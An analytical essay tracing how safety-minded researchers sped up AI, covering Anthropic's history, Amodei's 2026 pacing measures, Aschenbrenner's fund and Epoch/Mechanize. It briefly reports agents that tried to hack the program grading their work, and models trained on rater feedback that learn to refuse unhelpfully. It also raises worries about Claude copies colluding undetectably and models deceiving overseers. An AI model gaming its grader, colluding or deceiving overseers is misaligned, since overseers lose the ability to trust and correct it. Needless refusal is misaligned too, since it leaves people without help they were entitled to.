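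In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that grading these tasks may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. He expects oversight methods to become good enough to produce valuable training data for today's models but not to supervise much stronger ones. If so, companies would get the commercial benefit without the safety benefit. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, raises a similar worry. It also argues against aiming for an "AI CEO", an example people often use to motivate this research.

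Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments that almost any progress on alignment will make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He therefore thinks Ngo can't judge whether the work was harmful from the speed-up alone and has to weigh it against the benefits. He also said the situation would be worse if AI systems were excellent at making money but nearly useless for investigating other AI systems or gathering information about the risks.

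DeepSeek's experience partly supports this reply. Companies can already improve models on mathematics and programming with simple, checkable rewards, so without oversight research, AI might advance mainly on the tasks that are easiest to score. Safety work probably depends more than average on tasks that are harder to score. But so does capabilities research, since choosing a promising experiment takes judgement whatever its purpose. The case for differential progress depends on how much more safety researchers gain from better models than capabilities researchers do, and neither Marks nor Ngo has an estimate of that.

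### AI systems that do alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using Claude to do research on scalable oversight. In another project, Anthropic had Claude train models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure. Claude found fixes that improved the scores in all ten without making the models less capable.

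This result is useful, and it also illustrates Ngo's objection that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. A system that can train a model to score higher on an alignment benchmark can presumably try to do the same on a programming benchmark. Ngo finds it easy to imagine that automated alignment research, had it existed a few years earlier, would have produced reasoning models.

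Anthropic wrote in April that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors. It asked whether current models could help alignment researchers in the same way, so that alignment could keep up.

There is some reason to expect alignment to fall behind capabilities. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective results such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. Developers can also usually recover from a failed capabilities experiment and try again. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that training AI researchers to satisfy human reviewers concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. As a remedy, the paper proposes training AI systems to do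 hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, the same ability Ngo expects to speed up capabilities.

Joe Carlsmith, whose essay that commenter was responding to, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he accepts that conceptual work is especially hard to evaluate, but argues that AI could first automate the experimental parts of alignment research. Huge numbers of experiments might then improve the methods people need to evaluate the rest.

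Marks has a similar plan, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Each must be unable or unwilling to take over, must not sabotage the safety work, and must be good enough at that work to help. Small improvements in any of these are valuable if the plan has a chance of succeeding. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable measure of how close an AI takeover is, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He also worries that copies of Claude could cooperate in ways that are hard to detect.

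Marks says his main aim is not to put Anthropic ahead of its rivals, and suggests checking this by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research. He acknowledges that he has been publishing less, which he calls "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work is routine or reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it also makes models more commercially valuable, and he would have to fight colleagues to publish it.

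## Anthropic's founders after they left OpenAI

Five of Anthropic's founders had done central work on GPT-3 or the scaling laws. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the scaling-laws research, and Benjamin Mann was second author of the GPT-3 paper. They started the company in early 2021 with several colleagues, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Amodei's sister Daniela, who became its president.

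Dario and Daniela Amodei gave their reasons for leaving to the Future of Life Institute in March 2022. Daniela said the founders wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who shared a view of AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said they had already been making it inside OpenAI, and had concluded that it would be better to have an organisation that could make every strategic decision with it in mind. Critics, whose claims are second-hand, say the departure ended a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives and that Dario felt Sam Altman had misled him about the commercial release of GPT-3.

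Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a more ambitious reason. He recalled a plan to lower the risk from every company's AI by publishing safety methods that others could adopt and by setting an example they would feel pressure to match. In a 2022 interview he was more modest, saying that one organisation could do only so much and that he hoped Anthropic could be "a good citizen in the ecosystem". He already mentioned the idea of setting an example in that interview, but the interview is better evidence of how much the idea mattered at the start, because Anthropic had not yet released a product.

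### What they said about the frontier

After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders openly planned to work on capabilities. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic needed large models for its research and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", but shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than anyone else's. This limit still allowed a small lead in size, and he offered it as an opinion more than a promise. Daniela Amodei called capabilities the "central pillar" of the company's research, with safety research winding around it like a helix.

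A year later Anthropic stated its position more firmly in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. But it also thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

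Some people came away from private conversations believing that Anthropic had made a stronger commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern recalls a conversation in October 2022 from which he understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones. Some employees later said this had been the company's practice for a time but never a commitment. Since the evidence is people's memories of private conversations, it is hard to say whether Amodei made a promise or his listeners inferred one. The practice had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier. Critics complain that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

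### From a research assistant to a product

Anthropic began building an assistant before it had a product to sell. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes an attempt to make a text-based assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote that most alignment research had dealt with narrow systems or stayed theoretical, and that a lack of capable general-purpose AI no longer justified this. They started with simple methods, such as prompting a language model with sample conversations. These methods helped larger models more, and did not make large models less capable. The team also compared ways of training on human judgements, and found that learning from ranked answers worked much better than imitating good ones.

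These results were equally encouraging for alignment and for anyone planning a commercial assistant. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. He is right about what came of the work, but "inventing" is too strong. OpenAI was already testing InstructGPT with customers, so assistants of this kind were coming whether or not Anthropic studied them.

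Anthropic next trained its assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Anthropic classed such work as "alignment capabilities", a category it said was often economically valuable, and defended RLHF as real safety research. It argued that later methods, including constitutional training and automated tests for bad behaviour, depended on RLHF, and that more honest models could help with alignment research. It also argued that if alignment made models more valuable to customers, other developers would have a reason to invest in safety too.

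Ngo also thinks Anthropic stretched the word "harmless" to cover political acceptability, since many of its examples were about issues such as gender bias and offensive language. Anthropic tested for other harms too. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that when the company asked people to provoke the model into bad behaviour, its own scientists tended to ask how to take over the world, while outside contractors asked how to poison a neighbour's dog.

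Constitutional AI, the next method, replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. As Amodei explained to Fortune in 2023, developers write down a set of principles and give the model a task. A second copy of the model judges whether the answer follows the principles, and the developers use these judgements to train the first. The safety argument was that anyone could read the principles, whereas in ordinary RLHF the only reason for preferring one answer to another is the raters' average opinion.

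The method also made the assistant better. Human raters often reward a refusal because it does no harm, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to be unhelpful. Amodei said constitutional training did better on delicate questions, where an answer should inform without offending. When he gave both kinds of model a nonsense question about eating socks after meditating, the RLHF model gave a confused answer, while the constitutionally trained model identified the question as a joke.

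Constitutional AI needed less human labour, and Anthropic's own *Core Views on AI Safety* cites this as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. Ngo worries more about oversight, because he thinks Anthropic now relies on AI assistance so widely that it cannot reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, more than half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later explained that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing how it had achieved them, and that it began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller.

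Anthropic's decision to let OpenAI release a chatbot first is the best evidence that its founders would give up an advantage to avoid speeding up the field. Anthropic was a young company with a product that nobody else was selling, and even Ngo gives the founders credit for waiting. But the wait delayed public chatbots by months at most, because OpenAI was building one too. It may also have reduced Claude's lead without eliminating it. One reader of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the announcement, took the wording to mean that Claude was still a little ahead in March 2023, and thought the main disagreement with Anthropic was over how much it would intensify the race.

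By then Anthropic was selling Claude. Many of its early customers were businesses that wanted a model that would not behave unpredictably or make things up, so the company could present safety as a selling point. It also competed on capability. In July 2023 Amodei told Fortune that Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, enough to answer questions about a short book. Investors that year also heard about a planned model that would need around 10^25 operations to train, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3. Such a model could be useful for safety research, but it would very likely attract customers and competitors' attention too.

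Anthropic was among the leading AI developers by 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the big AI developers. In his November essay, he says Anthropic has at times given up parts of its "commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

### The case for a careful company at the front

Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because methods such as debate and constitutional training work only on large models. It also said that researchers have to see how safety changes with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it.

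Amodei later undercut the first of these reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. It compares trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models Anthropic built in 2021 and 2022 as a laboratory for alignment were weaker still. Amodei could reply that they were good enough for developing methods that worked on later models. But that benefit is narrower than the one the founders had hoped for, and it has to be weighed against the assistants and commercial competition that came out of the same work.

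The other argument is that Anthropic can influence other companies, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. The effect is stronger for a leading company, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

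The clearest example may be Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, which tied safety precautions to how capable its models became. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. However, the British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit that November, so competition was not the only cause. Critics say Anthropic later weakened some of its commitments, including one to plan for a pause. Companies that adopted such policies because Anthropic did could presumably follow it in weakening them.

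Whether Anthropic's influence justifies the speed at which it develops AI depends on who would otherwise have led the field. One reader who defended Anthropic argued that if everyone worried about AI refuses to build it, they mainly leave the work to people who worry less, and that any resulting delay is too small to justify this. That argument would be persuasive if worried staff reliably made their companies behave differently, but it is weaker if competition pushes every leading company towards the same decisions.

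### Critics and employees

In 2025 a critic who had come to regret supporting the founders wrote that they had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists" from the start. The critic thought that scaling GPT so fast, and then founding a company that competed on capabilities, each brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it. This argument depends on Anthropic's safety research being worth very little. The critic believed this but deliberately left out the technical details, so the argument is weakest on the research that Anthropic's defenders think provides the benefit.

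An employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, and called two of the critic's sources, Hao and the physicist Max Tegmark, unreliable on Anthropic. The employee also disagreed about whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy, and said that if the criticism had been right, they would "have quit and spoken out years ago". Before joining, they had written down conditions under which they would leave, and they added more as new policies appeared. The conditions included a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy, misleading the public about it, or abolishing the company's oversight trust without a good replacement.

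This is useful evidence that at least one insider had thought about when to leave and did not believe that point had come. It doesn't settle the facts, because the employee said they lacked time for a detailed response and relied partly on information outsiders cannot see. Another reader asked what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy first, which is a fair question about any commitment whose terms the company controls.

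The critic's account of lobbying is easier to check against later events. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. It objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices to require. After the bill was amended, Anthropic gave it qualified support, but the governor vetoed it. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing that government have the power to block the release and internal training of dangerous frontier models, which goes well beyond what Anthropic would accept in 2024. He may have been right to wait until the danger was clearer, but during those two years Anthropic and its rivals built much more powerful systems without such a law.

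Ngo thinks Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem that Amodei now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic, and that Anthropic rarely discusses this in public. The founders' own accounts of GPT-3 partly support his criticism, because in them the founders describe it mainly as a basis for safety research and say less about its effect on competition.

### Doubts in September 2026

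Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

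Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this case was different because key staff who stayed publicly agreed.

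Anthropic evidently had senior researchers who felt able to contradict its commercial interests in public, which was one of its founders' hopes for a safety-minded company. But it had also justified building frontier models as the way to learn how to make them safe, and more than five years after its founding, the head of its alignment science work thought it still lacked a plan.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several frontier AI companies called for slower development in the days after Coxon's post. In his essay that month, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the agents in the hacking incident OpenAI had disclosed had also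 tried to hack the program grading their work.

He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and called for governments and rival companies to coordinate on a slower pace. Evaluators had started work by November. The founders had promised this kind of support for restraint, but the other chief executives' statements make it harder to argue that only Anthropic would have provided it.

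### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

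Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

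| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week. The waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress, but researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from one model of a process that has never happened, so they are better for comparing the measures than for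 predicting dates.

Amodei and the forecasters are also measuring different things. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic a good part of its lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. So the delay is better evidence that the company will accept a commercial cost than that it has made the world much safer. It might still matter if Anthropic uses the time well. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which the estimate for the training delay leaves out.

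Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, while governments tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

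## Leopold Aschenbrenner, from OpenAI's Superalignment team to an AI investment fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for developing AI faster on the grounds that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety staff, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027 and urging the United States to build it before China. He then started an investment fund with the same name. The fund grew to a reported $45 billion, lost most of that in July 2026, and a week later invested $400 million in a start-up trying to make chips faster and more cheaply.

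### From philanthropy to alignment research

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian at 19 (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). He was already working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. His 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* modelled an economy in which new technology creates dangers and wealth pays for protection against them. Under moderate assumptions, the risk rises and then falls as people grow richer and spend more on safety. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but ends the dangerous period sooner, which improves humanity's chances overall. The model was about economic growth in general, but it shows that he did not equate safety with going slowly.

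In 2022 he worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff resigned that November as FTX collapsed. In March 2023 he wrote *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the source of the estimate of 300 safety researchers cited earlier. He argued that far too few people were working on alignment and that their research was not on track, but that a serious effort could solve the problem.

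OpenAI announced its Superalignment team that July, led by Sutskever and Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Aschenbrenner joined the team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research. Ngo, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* that Aschenbrenner was very active in arguing for safety, and calls some of that work admirable.

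### A weak model supervising a strong one

Aschenbrenner co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) with eleven others. Nobody could yet test how well people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the weak supervisor.
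2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap the strong model had recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the copy trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 percent of the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of the gap.

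When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the team also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor. But ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent when the task was predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Reward models perform this task in RLHF, so this result is the most relevant of these to supervising real assistants.

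Burns and colleagues also explained why the comparison might be too optimistic. GPT-4 had read much human writing about tasks like these during pretraining, whereas a future system might have to do things no person has done. Such a system might also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors. The paper did little to advance capabilities compared with GPT-3 or RLHF.

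### Two accounts of the dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and his co-author Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company accused both of leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his version to Patel in June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did a poor job of protecting its secrets from theft by foreign governments, and had shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also shared it with some board members. He said the company told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him rather than warning him. The alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning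 for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security. Both sides accept that he raised concerns, and he accepts that he shared a document. They disagree about which led to his departure, and outsiders cannot settle that without the company's internal records.

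### The argument of the essays

Aschenbrenner based the forecast on "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He estimated that the compute used for the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were adding the same again. Together these would multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, or by 10,000 between 2023 and 2027. He thought spending might grow faster than the trend, and his best guess was closer to 100,000. He added a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason.

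Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-2 had been roughly as capable as a preschool child and GPT-4 as capable as a clever high-school student. He expected effective compute to increase by about as much again by 2027, so he expected a similar jump in ability. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by then. He thought hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and arrive at superintelligence.

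Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is easier to defend than his comparison of models to schoolchildren. Under Kaplan's compute law, increasing compute 100,000-fold lowers a model's loss by about 44 percent, but no law connects that loss to the ability to do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that developers might run short of training text.

He argued that the United States should lead in AI because superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres quickly, and by stealing models and methods from American laboratories, which he considered very poorly guarded. He therefore wanted the laboratories to adopt far stricter security and to build their largest data centres in the United States or allied democracies. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028,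 in something like the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to alignment, which he called an unsolved problem that could end in catastrophe, although he was very optimistic about solving it. He expected researchers to muddle through with methods such as weak-to-strong generalisation until AI could take over the research. He also wanted the United States to have a large lead over China so that it could, if necessary, give up part of that lead to spend more time on alignment.

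This is close to Amodei's 2019 argument for scaling up GPT-2 ahead of less careful competitors. OpenAI's lead was brief, partly because it published its methods, and Aschenbrenner's demand for secrecy at least addresses that weakness. But a public essay announcing that AGI is three years away and will decide the balance of military power gives rivals a strong reason to hurry. If China responded by spending more, the race could use up the time the lead was meant to provide.

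### The forecast in late 2026

With a year still to go, Aschenbrenner's technical forecast looks much more likely to be right than most people expected in 2024. Amodei says AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, and Christiano thinks it might fully automate AI research within months or years. Aschenbrenner's date is no longer eccentric, though it could still be a year or more too early.

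The political forecast has been less accurate so far. The US government has settled for voluntary commitments from AI companies instead of running a national project.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner launched the fund in July 2024. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026), it started with roughly $225 million from investors including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bet mainly on companies that supply the AI industry, including the data-centre operator CoreWeave, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the power supplier Bloom Energy. It also bought a large stake in Anthropic.

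Aschenbrenner's fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025). By June 2026 it had more than $20 billion and had gained over 1,000 percent after fees since its launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Barchart reports a gain of about 270 percent for the first five months of 2026. That would turn $1.5 billion into only about $5.6 billion, so much of the growth must have come from new money or from gains late in 2025.

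Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund had also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three to one, a 10 percent fall in prices would cost the fund 40 percent of its own money. In July some of its main holdings fell by about 30 percent, and its lenders demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold most of the public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10 percent below market value. He told investors that the fund had lost 67 percent in the month but was still up 80 percent for the year.

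About $10 billion remained, including the Anthropic stake. A 67 percent loss implies that the fund had about $30 billion at the start of July, so the reported peak of $45 billion probably includes borrowed money or very brief gains.

The $400 million investment in Source Foundry followed in the first week of August. Webrazzi's *Source Foundry, 5 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 400 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) put the company's valuation at $5 billion. Stanford researchers founded the company to make chip production faster and cheaper, and the fund has now invested $500 million in it, according to CFi.CN's *AI对冲基金巨亏后仍投5亿押注芯片初创公司* (2026).

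The fund soon returned to the stock market. Its filing for 30 September listed more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, and much smaller positions in companies such as CleanSpark and IREN. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, but the filing does not show whether the fund still held them. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that in November Aschenbrenner was considering raising more money in 2027 and borrowing again, and estimates the Anthropic stake at $5 billion.

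These investments do not all affect AI progress equally. Buying shares on the stock market usually pays another investor, not the company, though heavy buying can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The sale to Citadel changed who owned the shares but took no money from data centres or chipmakers. Financing a start-up pays directly for new work, so Source Foundry is the clearest case of the fund trying to speed up AI. If the company succeeds, it will also ease the limit on chip supply that Christiano's overhang argument relied on.

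### Carl Shulman

Carl Shulman is the fund's research director and co-portfolio manager, according to a comment on *What just happened?* that Ngo attributes to the researcher Wei Dai. Insider Monkey, an investment site, calls him a co-founder. He worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013, and Ngo considers him one of the people most responsible for the intellectual foundations of early effective altruism.

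Shulman had studied AI races long before he joined the fund. In 2009 he co-wrote a paper on arms control and rapid AI progress, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled competitors who give up safety for speed. He has since argued that a pause would do much more good later, when AI is more dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the chance to pause then. That view is compatible with investing in AI today but does not explain why he should help finance faster chip production. Ngo lists him among the influential figures who have not published a retrospective on their effect on the field.

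### Drift or an open plan

Ngo had cited the Source Foundry investment as an example of safety people choosing whatever speeds up AI most. A commenter called this a strawman, arguing that Aschenbrenner openly wanted to race, so a faster race could not be an example of his efforts backfiring. The researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team, who agreed with much of Ngo's history, did not think of the fund as "ai safety people" either.

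Ngo replied that the fund's leaders were "very central examples of safety people". He pointed to Aschenbrenner's work at OpenAI and FTX, Shulman's history, and the fund's social ties, including Aschenbrenner's marriage to Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit. He reads Aschenbrenner's essays as another version of the claim that AGI is coming anyway, so safety-minded people may as well improve the race. He also thinks Aschenbrenner told himself that calling for a race would get important people to listen to ideas about safety. The two had discussed this criticism, and Ngo recalled that Aschenbrenner's reply was consistent with his reading, but he didn't remember it well enough to report it.

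The commenter accepted the point about Shulman but not the reading of the essays. Aschenbrenner presented the government project mainly as a prediction, but he also argued for it at length, including in a passage headed "Why The Project is the only way". The commenter thought Aschenbrenner sincerely wanted the United States to extend its lead, and considered this bad but not self-deceptive.

Ngo is right that Aschenbrenner came from the safety community. The 2023 post on alignment and his job at OpenAI are good evidence of a safety motive, and he made the same argument about a protective lead as Amodei. But the texts do not support a story of gradual drift or self-deception. By 2020 he had already argued that moving faster could be safer in the long run, and the essays set out his plan for a race before the fund had made its money. The essays were therefore part of a deliberate strategy.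 It is less certain that they count as driving capabilities, because he was persuading others to build AI and had not led the development of a major system himself.

The fund is harder to explain as part of that strategy. In his essays, Aschenbrenner defends an American lead as a way to buy time for alignment, but he does not explain how bets on memory chips and data centres would reduce the risk. The fund also gives him a large financial interest in rapid progress. If the United States needed to give up part of its lead for safety, as he proposed, the slowdown would probably hurt his investors.

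## The founders of Mechanize, from forecasting AI to automating work

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded the start-up Mechanize in 2025 to automate the whole economy. They came from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that had received millions of dollars from donors worried about AI risk, and some people in the safety community felt betrayed. But the three may never have worked at Epoch out of concern about AI risk. That makes them a less certain example of safety-motivated researchers than Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment before he financed faster progress.

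### Epoch AI and its donors

Epoch studies how quickly AI is advancing and tries to forecast where it will lead. Besiroglu co-founded it, and Erdil and Barnett were researchers there. Its main donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records the foundation's first general grant to Epoch, and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records the one the foundation made shortly before Mechanize's launch. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* lists a grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

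| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support |
| After June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | Not stated |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support for two years |
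| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics test |

Open Philanthropy's grants total about $13.3 million. It classed the general grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and said the research would help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic effects. A donor worried about AI could reasonably want that. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's purpose differently, giving its core mission as helping the public and the AI community, which includes the companies that build AI, to understand and measure AI capabilities.

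### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Existing models scored less than 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which scored just over 25 percent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the test.

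A contractor who had worked on the problems complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch said OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch was holding back a set to check results independently. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

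There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying two training methods and keeping the one that produces the higher score. FrontierMath also gave OpenAI an impressive result to announce, on a test that appeared to be independent. Mathematicians who objected to helping OpenAI had no chance to refuse, because nobody had told them who was paying.

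### How Mechanize trains AI agents

On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for "the full automation of the economy". They put the potential market at the total pay of the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year, including about $18 trillion in the United States.

Mechanize started with software engineering. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, describes environments in which an agent has to add a feature, deploy an application or debug unfamiliar code. Such an environment works roughly as follows:

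1. Engineers set up a programmer's workspace, with existing code and the usual tools, and write a task.
2. The agent reads the code, makes changes, runs programs and tries to fix whatever goes wrong.
3. Software grades the result, for example by running tests that the agent has not seen.
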